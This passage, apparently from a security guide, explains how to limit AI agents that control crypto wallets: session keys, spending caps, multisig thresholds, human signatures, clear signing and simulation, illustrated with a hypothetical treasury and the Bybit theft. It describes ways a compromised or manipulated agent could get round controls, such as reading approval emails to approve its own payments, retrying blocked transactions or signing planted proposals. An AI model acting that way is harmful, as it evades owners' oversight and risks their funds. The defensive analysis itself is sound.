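The original private key also keeps full control after the upgrade and can bypass any rule in the new code. If the agent's computer holds that key, a $1,000 limit in the code gives no protection. *EIP-7851* (Guo and Consigny, 2024) proposes letting an upgraded account permanently disable its original key, but it is still a draft. Even if Ethereum adopted it, token contracts that check signatures themselves could still accept permissions signed with the old key. For now, the owner has to keep the original key away from the agent or open a new smart account whose code sets from the start who controls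 it.

### Session keys and delegated permissions

A session key lets the agent sign transactions itself, but the account accepts them only within set limits and until a set time. Alchemy's *Agent wallets* (2026) lists session key permissions that can cap the amount of ether or of one named token, cap transaction fees, and restrict the key to one contract or to particular functions. Alchemy also offers a "root" permission with full access, but warns that it is very dangerous to grant.

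The token permission caps the running total of transfers and allowances. This closes one of the gaps described earlier, because an agent with a $1,000 cap cannot grant a $50,000 allowance. However, the permission as Alchemy describes it limits the amount of one token and has no list of approved recipients. If the treasury gave the key a $20,000 cap for a loan repayment, the agent might be able to send that money to a stranger.

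Delegation is a more general method. Under the ERC-7710 standard, a smart account can give another account permission to act for it. In MetaMask's version, the owner signs a delegation with a list of conditions, each enforced by its own small contract. To use the permission, the agent submits the delegation and its proposed action to a managing contract. That contract verifies the signatures, runs the checks required before the action, carries out the action, and then runs the checks required after it. If any check fails, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction.

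A custom condition checked after a repayment could enforce the treasury's minimum cash balance by cancelling any repayment that left less than $20,000. Another condition, checked beforehand, could block repayment while the loan's health factor was above 1.2.

MetaMask warns that a delegation without conditions gives unlimited authority over the account. Anyone can use a delegation that doesn't name the account allowed to use it. Passing work from one agent to another is safer, because an agent can only pass on the authority it was given, or less. If the treasury's agent may spend $100, it can let a helper spend $50 until Friday, but not $200.

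A related standard, ERC-7715, covers how an app or agent asks for a permission. People can't read ordinary delegations, so the owner depends on whoever wrote the request to explain it. With ERC-7715, the wallet shows the amount, start time and period in plain language, and the owner may be able to change them before agreeing. For example, the owner could reduce a request for $1,000 a day to $200 a day, but would still have to judge whether that limit is sensible.

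### Restricting functions and parameters

Many organisations keep their funds in Safe, a smart account. Gnosis Guild's *Evolving Smart Accounts with Onchain Permissions* introduces the second version of the Zodiac Roles Modifier, a contract that attaches to a Safe and gives other addresses limited roles. A role can restrict which contracts and functions its holder calls and which values the holder enters. It can also limit amounts and how often the holder uses a permission. Gnosis Guild names AI agents among the possible holders.

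The treasury's loan shows why all these levels matter. Each row of the table adds a condition to the one above it.

| The agent may | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Call the lending contract | It borrows more or withdraws the collateral |
| Call only the repayment function | It pays off somebody else's debt |
| Name only the treasury as the borrower | It spends all $50,000 and leaves nothing for suppliers |
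| Repay at most $20,000 a day | It repays when there was no need |

The role should restrict the token allowance for the repayment in the same way. The most likely remaining mistake is then an unnecessary repayment, which costs the organisation little.

Gnosis Guild reports that every payment with the Gnosis Card, a Visa card, passes through the Roles Modifier, and that ENS DAO, GnosisDAO and Balancer use it to let the asset manager karpatkey handle their funds. These cases show that detailed permissions are practical at scale. In the DAO cases, the permissions restrict professional managers, who presumably notice when a rule no longer fits. An agent may instead keep trying variations of a blocked transaction, so its owner should investigate repeated refusals.

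### Where the check runs

Several companies sell "agent wallets" that keep the private key away from the model, but they enforce their limits in different places. Some use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that other software on the same machine should not be able to read. The service keeps the key there and signs only requests that pass its rules.

| Where the limit runs | What it can check | Whom the owner has to trust |
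|---|---|---|
| In the account, on the blockchain | Contracts, functions, parameters, token amounts, times and balances on that blockchain | The authors of the account's code, and anyone who can upgrade it |
| In a signing service with protected hardware | The same details of a proposed transaction, and also its simulated effects, dollar value and links to known scams | The company that runs the service, and the maker of the hardware |
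| In the agent's own software | Anything available to the agent, including the invoice and the conversation | The developer, every update, and all other software with access to the machine |

A rule enforced by the blockchain is the hardest for a compromised agent to avoid, because it applies no matter which program submits the transaction. But the rule cannot read an invoice, and it needs a source of prices to limit ether by dollar value. It also counts spending on only one blockchain, so a $1,000 daily cap on each of three blockchains allows $3,000 a day in total.

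A signing service can combine more information and keep one total across several blockchains. According to Alchemy, Turnkey runs its policy engine inside the same protected hardware that holds the keys, while Crossmint puts its limits in the smart account. If a signing service that the owner relies on fails, legitimate transactions can also be blocked. An outage on the night when ether falls 25% would block the treasury's loan repayment.

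Checks in the agent's software are useful for comparing a payment with the invoice that prompted it, but they are a poor final barrier, particularly if the same machine holds the signing key. An agent that can run commands might call the signing program directly and skip the check.

Alchemy recommends checking an agent's transactions in a signing service and backing that check with limits on the blockchain. It sells both, but the advice is sound because the account's limits would still apply if the service had a fault. Alchemy's command-line sessions, however, only list the kinds of action an agent may take. If that list includes sending money, the session itself does not cap ordinary transfers, so an owner who wants a cap needs Alchemy's session keys.

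### How spending caps add up

A fixed daily cap limits the money spent since the last reset, usually at midnight. With a cap of $1,000, the agent can spend $1,000 at 23:59 and another $1,000 at 00:01. Such a cap is cheap to run on a blockchain because the contract needs to store only the amount spent and the time of the last reset.

A rolling cap adds up the payments of the previous 24 hours whenever the agent proposes a new one. At 00:01 the total still includes the $1,000 from two minutes earlier, so the second payment fails. The agent has to wait until 23:59 that evening, when the first payment drops out of the total.

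Rolling caps do much less about a slow theft. Suppose an attacker takes $1,000 at once, then $1,000 more after 24, 48 and 72 hours. If the owner notices at the end of the third day, the loss is $4,000. In general,

largest loss under a rolling daily cap = daily cap × (full days before someone stops the agent + 1)

A fixed cap can add at most one more day's allowance to this figure. The choice between a fixed and a rolling cap therefore matters for sudden losses, but for slow ones the time before anyone notices matters more. Checking the treasury's payments every morning reduces the largest possible loss under the rolling cap to $2,000. A weekly cap of $1,500 would limit the loss to that amount even if nobody checked for three days, as long as the cap did not reset during that time.

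The unit of a spending limit matters as much as its period. Solana's *Wallet policies* describes a daily limit for a payment service on that blockchain. The limit resets at midnight UTC and counts each token separately, in units of that token. A limit of 1,000 therefore allows 1,000 dollar-backed USDC tokens and also 1,000 SOL, Solana's own currency, on the same day. Solana advises owners who want different limits for different tokens to use separate wallets.

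Designers also have to decide when a payment starts to count toward a limit. Solana counts transfers that are still pending. An engine that counts a payment only after it has gone out needs another way to stop two nearly simultaneous requests from each spending the same remaining $1,000.

### What a cap on value misses

A cap on value can miss unlimited token allowances and permits, such as Permit2 signatures. Signing a permit doesn't send a transaction, so a limit that checks only transactions doesn't cover it. A service can refuse to sign permits for unknown recipients. A smart account can also reject permits signed with the agent's key, because a token contract has to call the account's code to check the signature.

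A cap on value also does not prevent changes to the account itself, such as adding an owner, installing a module or replacing its code, so the agent's key should have no access to these functions.

A cap can also count harmless movements of funds as spending. In MetaMask's example, a wallet swaps $10 of USDC for ether and then the ether for another stablecoin, which adds $20 to the day's outflow. If the treasury's agent used the same route to pay a $600 invoice, the two swaps and the payment would count as $1,800, before fees. With a $1,000 limit, the agent would have to ask the owner to approve a payment that was well within budget. The owner might then raise the limit to $2,000, which would also allow $2,000 of ordinary transfers.

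A cap on outflows also does not catch bad prices. If the agent swaps $1,000 of stablecoins for a token worth $100, the swap counts as $1,000 against the cap, just as a fair trade would. Only a rule that sets a minimum amount received would distinguish the two.

### MetaMask Agent Wallet

MetaMask's wallet for agents combines most of these controls. MetaMask's *Architecture* explains that, in the wallet's standard form, the company's servers keep the keys in a trusted execution environment, and the agent sends its requests through a command-line program. The service may simulate the transaction, scan it for threats and compare it with the owner's policies. It then signs the transaction or pauses it until the owner responds. MetaMask describes this as self-custody, although the owner relies on the company to run the service and apply the rules.

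The owner chooses between Guard Mode and the looser Beast Mode. According to MetaMask, they differ as follows.

| Event | Guard Mode | Beast Mode |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner finds a malicious transaction or a risky contract | Owner must approve | Owner must approve |
| The network, contract or recipient is not on the owner's lists | Owner must approve | No lists apply |
| Spending would exceed the rolling 24-hour limit | Owner must approve | No limit applies |

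In Guard Mode, the wallet asks the owner to set the outflow limit at the first transaction, and raising it later requires approval. The company's pages differ on malicious transactions. *Architecture* says that the wallet automatically rejects them, but also that the owner can approve flagged ones. The guide to the two modes lists malicious transactions among those a person may approve. An owner who wants an absolute block therefore cannot assume that there is one.

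MetaMask documents several gaps in the outflow limit. The limit does not cover signatures such as Permit2, and tracking can be imprecise when a transaction does not pass through the company's servers. The wallet may also be unable to track the outflow reliably when it cannot simulate a transaction, and MetaMask tells owners to rely on their lists of permitted addresses in that case. Without those lists, the transactions whose effects are hardest to predict could escape the limit.

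The wallet also lets an owner supply an existing secret phrase, from which the software derives the keys. The two modes and their limits do not apply then, and MetaMask lists policy-based approval as "coming soon". MetaMask instructs owners to put the phrase in a setting on the computer that runs the wallet program. An agent with enough access to that computer could presumably read the phrase and sign anything with other software.

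Even in the standard form, the owner should do the setup or check the result, because an automated setup selects Guard Mode if nobody specifies a mode. MetaMask tells agents to ask the user first and then state the mode explicitly, but this is an instruction to a model, the kind of safeguard that the wallet's policies are meant to replace.

The way approval requests reach the owner can also undermine the policy. MetaMask sends them to a mobile app or as a link by email, depending on how the owner signed in. The treasury's agent probably reads email to collect invoices. If it could open the mailbox that receives the approval links, it might be able to approve its own transactions, so the owner should use the mobile app or a mailbox that the agent cannot reach.

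MetaMask offers cover of up to $10,000 a month, a fifth of the treasury's cash, for transactions that it has deemed safe and that are eligible under the terms of its protection service. An owner should set the agent's limits without counting on this cover.

### How Circle's agent wallet differs

Circle, which issues USDC, limits its agent wallet differently. According to Circle's documentation, the owner sets four caps together, for each transaction, day, week and month. If the owner sets none, the wallet can move up to 100 USDC a month, so forgetting to set them causes inconvenience rather than a large loss. Circle rejects requests above the limit, whereas MetaMask asks the owner to approve them.

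Circle counts the full amount of a token allowance against the agent's limit when the agent requests it. A swap therefore counts once, and an agent with a $1,000 limit cannot grant a $50,000 allowance in USDC. However, the limits cover only USDC and the euro stablecoin EURC. They would not count the treasury's ether, so the owner would need other rules to protect the $150,000 of collateral.

The contract address list checks which contract the agent calls, but not who receives an allowance. If the owner lists the USDC contract so that the agent can make swaps, the agent can grant anyone a USDC allowance up to the spending limit, unless a separate recipient rule forbids it. Allowances granted earlier also remain usable outside Circle's checks, so an owner should cancel them before moving an existing wallet's work to a safer system.

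Changing a policy requires a one-time code, which Circle emails to the address used for the agent's session. As with MetaMask's links, this protects the policy only if the agent cannot read the code.

Neither product's limit on total spending suits the treasury's loan. A $20,000 repayment would exceed a $1,000 daily limit, so MetaMask would hold it for approval by an owner who is asleep, and Circle would block it. Raising the limit to $20,000 would allow the repayment but would also let the agent spend up to $20,000 a day on supplier payments.

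The organisation can avoid the conflict by separating the money. It could keep $3,000 in a wallet for invoices, with a $1,000 daily cap and a list of approved suppliers, and have a person top it up. The other $47,000 and the loan would stay in a smart account whose rules let the agent repay up to $20,000 of the organisation's own debt and do nothing else. If every rule on the invoice wallet failed, the agent could lose at most $3,000, unless someone topped up the wallet before noticing the failure.

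## Requiring a human signature

A person must approve any transaction involving the treasury's main account, such as a top-up for the invoice wallet, a $5,000 bill or a withdrawal of collateral, except for loan repayments within the set limit. The firmest way to enforce this is to make the transaction require a signature from that person's own key.

A confirmation button is much weaker than a required signature, because the program behind the button holds the key, and anyone who controls that program can sign without the click. If a transaction needs the person's own key, the network or the account rejects it without that person's signature. MetaMask's agent wallet falls in between. It pauses a transaction until the owner responds, but the company's servers enforce the pause rather than the blockchain.

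A signature also covers the exact contents of a transaction, so it stops being valid if someone later changes the amount or the recipient. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026), which proposes a system for checking company payments before anyone signs them, points to a similar rule in European banking that ties each authentication code to one amount and one payee. The paper also warns that a threshold signature shows only that enough key shares were used, not that the organisation authorised the payment. Any signature has a similar limit, since it proves only that someone or something used a key. The value of requiring a human signature therefore depends on how well the person's key is kept separate from the agent.

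### Three ways to hold the keys

A hardware wallet is a small device that stores a private key and signs only after its holder confirms the details on the device's own screen. The manufacturer Ledger launched tools for AI agents in July 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Ledger launches Agent Stack to keep AI agents away from crypto keys* (2026) reported. With Ledger's command-line program, an agent can read balances and past transactions without the device. To send money, the agent prepares a transaction, which the program broadcasts only if a person approves it on the device.

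The device has to be plugged into the computer, which suits someone working alongside the agent. For agents that run elsewhere, Ledger offers a queue where proposals wait until the person is ready to review them. One example is an agent that drafts a swap when ether drops 10% in a day. The wait is awkward for that task because the price may have moved by the time anyone looks, and a sample quote in the command-line guide is valid for 30 seconds.

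This arrangement relies on one person. A thief who deceives them or finds the written backup of their key can take everything in the account.

A multisig spreads the authority over several keys. A Safe account stores a list of owners and a threshold, the number of owners who must sign. According to the Safe Foundation, when someone submits a transaction, the contract computes a hash of its contents, checks that each signer is an owner and each signature is valid, and counts the signatures. If there are too few, the call fails. Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions* describes a setup in which the agent is one of the owners. The agent signs its proposal and sends it to Safe's transaction service, where the human owners see it in a queue, add their signatures and execute it.

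Each person can keep their key on a hardware wallet, which combines the two arrangements. Ledger's *CLI Overview* describes a program that lets agents operate a Safe this way. The program also accepts software keys, but Ledger restricts those to testing because transactions could go through without a person confirming them on a device.

Threshold signing produces one ordinary signature from several key shares without assembling the key. It requires a person's participation only if the holders of the other shares cannot sign without them. *Guardian*, a wallet design for AI agents, gives one share each to the agent, a policy service and a person, and any two can sign. Normally, the agent and the policy service sign without the person. Its maker, Agentokratia, advertises "No human approval required on each transaction" in *The Financial OS for the Agent Economy* (2026).

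The wallet company Cobo leaves the owner out of the agent's payments. The agent's machine holds one share of the signing key and Cobo holds the other, while the owner's phone and Cobo hold the shares of a separate key for payments the owner starts. Cobo says an attacker who steals one share cannot move funds. But Cobo co-signs transactions that pass the wallet's policy rules, so an attacker who controls the agent's machine could presumably propose a payment within those rules and receive the second signature automatically.

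An owner who wants human approval could require the agent, the policy service and the person all to sign, but losing any one share would freeze the money. A better division has four shares, two for the person and one each for the agent and the policy service, with three needed to sign. The person can then sign with either of the others, but those two cannot sign without the person. The person's shares need a secure backup, since losing both would freeze the money.

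The shares also have to be kept in different places. Agentokratia's self-hosted version leaves all three with the owner, who gains little from splitting the key if all the shares are on one server.

The table draws on Alqithami's comparison of multisigs and threshold signing, with hardware wallets added.

| | Hardware wallet | Multisig | Threshold signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders see | An ordinary account | The owners' addresses and the threshold | An ordinary account |
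| Cost | The device and ordinary fees | Higher fees, because a contract checks the signatures | Ordinary fees, plus the systems that hold the shares |
| Blockchains | Those the device supports | Those where the contract runs | Any that accept the type of signature produced |
| Changing the signing rules | Move the funds to another account | A transaction that the owners sign | Often possible without a transaction |
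| What a compromised agent can do | Propose misleading transactions | Propose them and add one signature | Add its share, and obtain any shares that other parties supply automatically |
| What one deceived person can do | Sign away everything | Supply one signature | Supply their share or shares |

The cryptography adds little delay. *Guardian* reports a median signing time of 1.1 seconds with all the parties on one computer, although signing would be slower over a real network.

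A multisig seems the best fit for the treasury. The treasury holds everything on Ethereum and makes a small number of large transactions, so a multisig's higher fees hardly matter. Anyone can check on the blockchain how many signatures the account needs, but thieves can also see the signers' addresses. The Ethereum Foundation's *Multisig SOP*, a set of operating rules for signers, requires them never to reveal that they are signers and to use a separate address for each multisig.

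### Counting the people

Safe recommends a 2-of-3, 3-of-5 or 5-of-7 account with the agent as one signer. Suppose the treasury chooses 2-of-3, and the owners are the agent, the director and the treasurer. Three pairs can execute a transaction:

- the agent and the director
- the agent and the treasurer
- the director and the treasurer

Every pair of signers includes a person because only one of the three owners is an agent. If the agent breaks down, the two people can still approve transactions without it, and losing any one key still leaves enough signers.

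According to Safe, nobody can compromise such an account by convincing the agent to execute a malicious transaction, which is true when the agent acts alone. But the agent signs whatever it proposes, so a malicious proposal enters the queue with one of its two required signatures, and one deceived person can supply the other. A director who hears "two out of three" may assume that a colleague will also look at the payment, when the other signature came from the software that proposed it.

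If an agent and four people own a 3-of-5 account, at least two people must sign every transaction, so a thief who controls the agent still has to deceive two people. In general, the minimum number of people who must sign is the threshold minus the number of keys that agents hold. In Safe's *Multi-Agent Setup*, two agents and two people own the account and the threshold is two, so the agents can execute a transaction that no person has seen. Raising the threshold to three would require at least one person to sign.

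Adding people can make an account less safe. The contract counts only signatures, not refusals, so the director can still sign a payment that the treasurer has rejected. If each person independently catches 70% of bad transactions, the rate used in the earlier cost calculation, the chance that at least one of the two signs a given bad transaction is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, compared with 30% for one person with a hardware wallet.

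The table extends the calculation to other arrangements, assuming that the agent has proposed a bad transaction and has signed it if able to. The last column instead covers a legitimate transaction and assumes that each person has an 80% chance of answering within an hour.

| Arrangement | People who must sign | Bad transaction passes if others can sign after a refusal | Bad transaction passes if the first refusal ends it | Enough people answer within an hour |
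|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's hardware wallet | 1 | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| 2-of-3: agent and two people | 1 | 51% | 30% | 96% |
| 3-of-5: agent and four people | 2 | 35% | 9% | 97% |
| 5-of-7: agent and six people | 4 | 7% | 0.8% | 90% |
| 2-of-3: three people, agent only proposes | 2 | 22% | 9% | 90% |

The easiest improvement is for the signers to agree that one refusal puts a request on hold until they have talked. In a 3-of-5 account, this cuts the chance of a bad payment from 35% to 9%. The contract does not enforce the agreement, and the figures understate the risk if all the signers see the same false display, as signers did in the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit.

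In the last row, the agent can prepare transactions for the owners but cannot sign them. Safe's *Proposers* describes this role. A proposer has less power than an owner because its actions don't count toward the signature threshold. It can still execute a transaction once enough owners have signed, so the agent may affect the timing. The treasury would need a third person to use this arrangement. A 2-of-2 account owned by the director and the treasurer would also require both of them to sign, but it would freeze if either lost their key.

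### Ways around the threshold

A Safe's owners change the account's rules the same way they spend its money. The agent and one deceived person could therefore lower the threshold of a 2-of-3 account to one signature, and the agent could then empty it alone. A reviewer who studies every $20,000 payment might approve the change because it moves no money.

The payments service Dakota can guard against this by turning on a feature that stops an agent's key from counting towards a customer's quorum for changes to signers or policies, even if the key belongs to the group. In a Safe, owners can get the same protection by making the agent a proposer.

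The weakness can also arise when the account is created. In Safe's guide, the agent creates the account and adds the two people, so software that the agent runs chooses the owners and the threshold. The Ethereum Foundation requires a check after deployment that the contract is a genuine Safe with no hidden signers. Having a person create the account and add the agent afterwards would be simpler.

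A module is a separate contract that the owners authorise to act through their Safe. Enabling one takes the threshold number of signatures, but it can then execute transactions without the Safe checking for the owners' signatures. The treasury's agent could use one such module, the Roles Modifier, to repay the loan while both signers are asleep.

A flaw in a module can expose the whole account. In May 2026, according to the security company Halborn, an attacker took about $3.2 million from 86 Safes in two hours through SquidRouterModule, a third-party module with no official link to the Squid service it was named after. The module accepted a fixed piece of text as proof that a request was genuine, and anyone could copy that text from its published code. The attacker needed no new signature from any owner. Checking whether a Safe really needs two signatures therefore means looking at its enabled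 modules as well as its threshold.

### From request to expiry

Privy supplies wallets to app developers. According to its documentation, a request for approval starts as pending. A signer who has approved it sees it as granted while it waits for the others. Once enough people have approved, Privy executes the request, or marks it as failed if, for example, the balance is too low. Cancelling the request marks it as rejected, and it expires if it is still pending after 72 hours. Privy also dismisses a pending request when its wallet changes, so nobody can execute an old proposal under new rules.

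If nobody responds, the transaction therefore does not go ahead, which is right for an invoice. The 72-hour limit is less obviously right, and Ledger's service for institutions allows seven days. A request should expire when the facts behind it go out of date, perhaps after a few minutes for a swap and several days for a new supplier's bill. The agent can then propose the transaction again with current figures. The loan repayment is the exception, since the treasury authorised it in advance.

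Signatures on a Safe transaction remain valid even if the owners abandon the request, until the account executes a transaction with the same serial number. The owners can therefore cancel the request by executing a different transaction with that number. The Ethereum Foundation warns signers against approving transactions numbered far ahead of the account's current one.

The theft from Drift, a DeFi project on the Solana blockchain, shows why old approvals are dangerous. According to the security company BlockSec, an attacker misled two of the five members of Drift's Security Council into signing transactions in advance, then later used them in quick succession to take control. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) puts the loss at $280 million. A compromised AI agent could collect signatures and wait in the same way, although BlockSec's account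 does not involve one.

Safe says that collecting approvals can take "minutes or hours", and ranks human approval as the most secure of the agent setups but not the fastest. The Ethereum Foundation expects its signers to be ready within 48 hours of a request, or 24 in an emergency. Either wait is too long if the treasury's loan is close to liquidation.

Backup signers shorten the wait only if they are not away at the same time. The Foundation's signers must tell a coordinator when they will be unavailable, and must rehearse every quarter if they rarely use the multisig. The treasury could name one duty signer each week and pass a request to the other signer if the first doesn't answer within two hours. Each signer needs their own key, because if the director lends the treasurer a device before going on holiday, one person can supply two signatures.

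The Foundation also requires signers of a partly signed transaction to confirm that the holder of the first key signed it willingly. When the first signer is an agent, asking it proves little, because a planted instruction could affect both the payment and the agent's answer. The second signer should instead check the transaction against the invoice, or call the supplier on a number the organisation already had.

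### Requiring both a person and a model

Buterin calls the human and the language model the new two factors of confirmation, and hopes each will catch the other's mistakes. When he asked his own agent to draft what looked like a scam email, the model refused the first time and told him to reconsider the second time. He expects future attacks to be more sophisticated, so he also wants a person to confirm, which a hardware wallet already makes possible.

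How much the pair adds depends on how often both make the same mistake. If each misses a share p of bad transactions, and φ is the correlation between their errors, then

share that both miss = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

At φ = 0 the person's and the model's errors are independent, and at φ = 1 the two always fail together. If each misses 30% and their errors are independent, only 9% gets past both.

In two studies, people's errors correlated with those of language models, though less strongly than models' errors correlated with each other. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of three people with language models on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. The error correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models. The people and Anthropic's Sonnet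 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which tested how well people and models recognise synthetic legal evidence, found correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models, and 0.66 to 0.84 between models.

| Correlation of errors | Bad transactions that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% |
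| 0.3 (people and models, synthetic evidence) | 15% |
| 0.41 (people and a model, safety questions) | 18% |
| 0.60 (two models, safety questions) | 22% |
| 1 (identical) | 30% |

The evidence supports a weaker version of Buterin's case. Requiring a model's agreement would cut the missed transactions from 30% to about 15% to 18%, a useful reduction but much smaller than if the person and the model made errors independently. The estimate is rough because neither study tested blockchain transactions, and Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models found hard. An attacker who forges a convincing invoice may also fool both the person and the model.

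A second model is a poorer check than a human signer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. Better prompts may not help much. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and models' forecasting errors were also positively correlated, and that changing the prompts was unlikely to remove the overlap consistently.

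The order of the two checks also matters. In Shi and colleagues' study, people working unaided were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% for people who saw Sonnet's suggested answers. The comparison does not prove that the suggestions caused the drop, but it is a good reason for a wallet to record the person's decision before it shows the model's.

The agent's own signature can't count as the model's approval, because an agent routinely signs the payments it proposes, including any mistaken ones. The second factor has to be a separate model, preferably from another developer, that reads the transaction and the invoice rather than the agent's summary. The treasury's 2-of-3 account doesn't enforce Buterin's rule, since the director and the treasurer can approve a payment together without a model.

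Requiring both approvals also blocks more good payments. If the person wrongly refuses 2% of them and the model independently refuses 5%, about 7% are blocked. An outage can block all of them. Alqithami points out that a wallet that needs an automated policy service's signature depends on that service being available, but if the signature is optional, the policy is only advice. An attacker who can't steal the money could still stop payments by disrupting a service that must sign.

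Buterin's slow human override deals with this well enough for an invoice, but not for an urgent loan repayment. The treasury should leave the second model out of loan repayments and require it for large transactions that can wait, such as withdrawing collateral or paying a new supplier $5,000.

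## Showing the reviewer what will happen

A required signature protects the treasury only if the signer knows what the transaction will do. On 21 February 2025, thieves emptied an account belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, although every transaction from it needed three people's signatures. They took more than $1.4 billion according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), or about $1.5 billion according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

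### What Bybit's signers saw and signed

Bybit kept the money in a Safe, and its signers reviewed transactions on Safe's website. The attackers had altered the website through a Safe developer's compromised computer, in a way that affected only Bybit. The signers apparently saw a routine transfer between Bybit's own accounts. Their wallets received a different transaction, which replaced the account's program with one the attackers controlled. Once three people had signed it, the attackers could take everything in the account.

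The account worked as designed, because three owners really had signed the instructions it received. But all three relied on the same website, so their errors were almost perfectly correlated, and a fourth signer looking at the same page would have added little protection.

The attackers did not control the screens of the signers' hardware wallets. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, who signed last, said the website looked correct and that he did not check the data on his Ledger device. Checking would have been hard anyway. According to a reconstruction by Rivas and colleagues, a compatible device would have shown an unfamiliar address, an operation type of 1 instead of 0, and a long string of hexadecimal characters. Type 1 is a "delegatecall", which runs another contract's code with control over the account's data. Bybit had signed a legitimate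 delegatecall the month before, so even a signer who noticed the number might have accepted it.

### Blind signing and structured data

Blind signing means approving a transaction without being able to read its effects. The Ethereum Foundation's *Trillion Dollar Security* (2025) lists it among the most significant security problems facing Ethereum's users.

EIP-712, a standard for signing structured data, is part of the remedy. Without structure, a wallet may receive a message as a plain string of bytes. The standard gives the message typed fields, so a wallet can show "amount" or "recipient" next to each value (Ethereum Improvement Proposals, *EIP712*).

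Safe's owners sign messages in the EIP-712 format. The "data" field of a Safe transaction usually contains a second instruction, addressed to another contract. EIP-712 provides a name for this field but no description of its contents, so a signer can read the outer fields and still sign without knowing what the inner instruction does.

### Descriptions that a wallet can display

Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, propose a format for the missing explanations. The developer of a contract writes a descriptor, a file that tells wallets how to display calls to that contract. The wallet then works through these steps:

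1. It checks that the blockchain and the contract's address match those in the descriptor.
2. It uses the first four bytes of the instruction to find the function's entry.
3. It displays the purpose given there, such as "Send".
4. It converts each value into readable form, for example by putting the decimal point in the right place or replacing an address with a trusted name.

Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* illustrates this with USDT, a dollar stablecoin whose contract records amounts in millionths of a token. If the treasury paid a $600 bill in USDT, the raw instruction would contain 600000000. With the descriptor, the signer would see "Send", "600 USDT" and the recipient. For a swap, a descriptor can show the amount paid and the least the trader will accept in return.

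The address check in step 1 would have mattered at Bybit, where the attackers gave their function the same four-byte code as an ordinary token transfer. A wallet that looked only at the code could have labelled it "transfer", but a descriptor for a real token would not have matched the attackers' contract. However, when a wallet has no descriptor for an inner instruction, the draft standard lets it display a hash, a short hexadecimal fingerprint of the data. Another line of hexadecimal probably wouldn't have stopped Bybit's signers, though a clear warning about an unknown contract might have.

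A group of wallet developers and security companies launched the standard with the Ethereum Foundation on 12 May 2026 (Bruikman, 2026, *Clear Signing*). Ledger started the work and first hosted the registry of descriptors, which the Foundation now looks after as a neutral party. Developers can add descriptors without redeploying existing contracts, according to Ethereum's guide *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*. Bankless' *Ethereum's Clear Signal* counted more than 40 protocols shortly after the launch, including Aave and Safe, both of which the treasury uses.

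Anyone can contribute a descriptor, so its presence in the registry doesn't prove that it is accurate. Under a related proposal, ERC-8176, an auditor can sign an attestation that a descriptor faithfully represents its contract. Each wallet company decides which auditors to trust, and its wallet should check whether they have withdrawn an attestation. The owner therefore depends on that choice as well as on the descriptor's author.

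For contracts with no descriptor, the security company Cyfrin has written another standard, ERC-8213, which produces a short fingerprint of the exact data awaiting signature. Signers who compare fingerprints on two devices could detect a substitution like the one at Bybit, but they would still not know what the transaction does.

### What a readable display leaves out

Clear signing translates a transaction into readable terms, but it cannot show whether the invoice is genuine, the price is fair or the treasury can afford the payment. A wallet can correctly display "Send 5,000 USDT" with a thief's address, or clearly describe a swap into a worthless token.

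The names in the display need checking too. Anyone can create a token called USDT, and a compromised naming service can attach a familiar name to the wrong address. Castillo and colleagues therefore want wallets to show full addresses beside names and to warn about tokens they do not recognise. An upgradeable contract also keeps the same address when its owner replaces the code, so a descriptor written for the old code may be wrong.

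A plain-language summary can also leave out the important part. In the forum thread *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a contributor asked an AI model to explain a Safe transaction that combined a token allowance with a deposit into a lending contract. The summary was easy to follow but did not mention that the Safe would use a delegatecall, the operation attackers used against Bybit. The delegatecall was harmless in this case, because Safe uses one to run several instructions as a batch.

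A treasury that uses batches cannot ban delegatecalls, but it can allow them only to a known batching contract. Rivas and colleagues think a check against predefined policies might have prevented the Bybit theft. Such a check has to examine the data the hardware wallet will sign, or run inside the account. At Bybit, the altered website replaced the transaction just before it reached the signers' wallets, so a check on the original proposal would have found nothing wrong.

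### Simulation and its limits

Clear signing describes what a transaction instructs a contract to do, and simulation predicts the result. For a swap, clear signing might show "at least 19,600 stablecoins" while the simulation shows 19,802. Simulation can also expose a contract that would take more than it should despite its harmless description.

A simulation is only accurate for the blockchain state it was run on, so an earlier transaction in the same block can make it wrong. *WalletProbe* (2025), a study of browser wallets, found this weakness in all ten wallet extensions that had a simulator.

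In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) calls such changes state drift. He wrote 260 scenarios for an agent's wallet, 140 of which would cause harm unless stopped. In 50 of the harmful ones, the attacker changed something between the check and the execution, for example by raising a token's transfer fee or replacing a contract's code. A guard that simulated each transaction and compared the result with a policy stopped 81 of the other 90 harmful scenarios but none of these 50.

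Ghosh designed both the scenarios and the defence he was testing, so the percentages are weak evidence about real attacks. The weakness does not depend on his choices, because no simulation can include a change that has not happened yet. He also found that a clean simulation made a language model reviewing the transactions more likely to approve these attacks. It might have the same effect on a person, though he did not test this.

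Some transactions are hard to simulate. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of DAO votes, found that directly simulating a proposal's execution often fails because the contracts check who is calling them and whether earlier steps have taken place. Its method instead runs the proposal through the whole voting procedure on a copy of the blockchain. Inabinet points out in *Ethereum Foundation Introduces Clear Signing to End Blind Transaction Approvals* that a simulation may also misleadingly show a transfer between blockchains as a total loss, because the money has left one blockchain and has not yet arrived on the other. A malicious contract can also check the time or the block number and act harmlessly until a certain moment.

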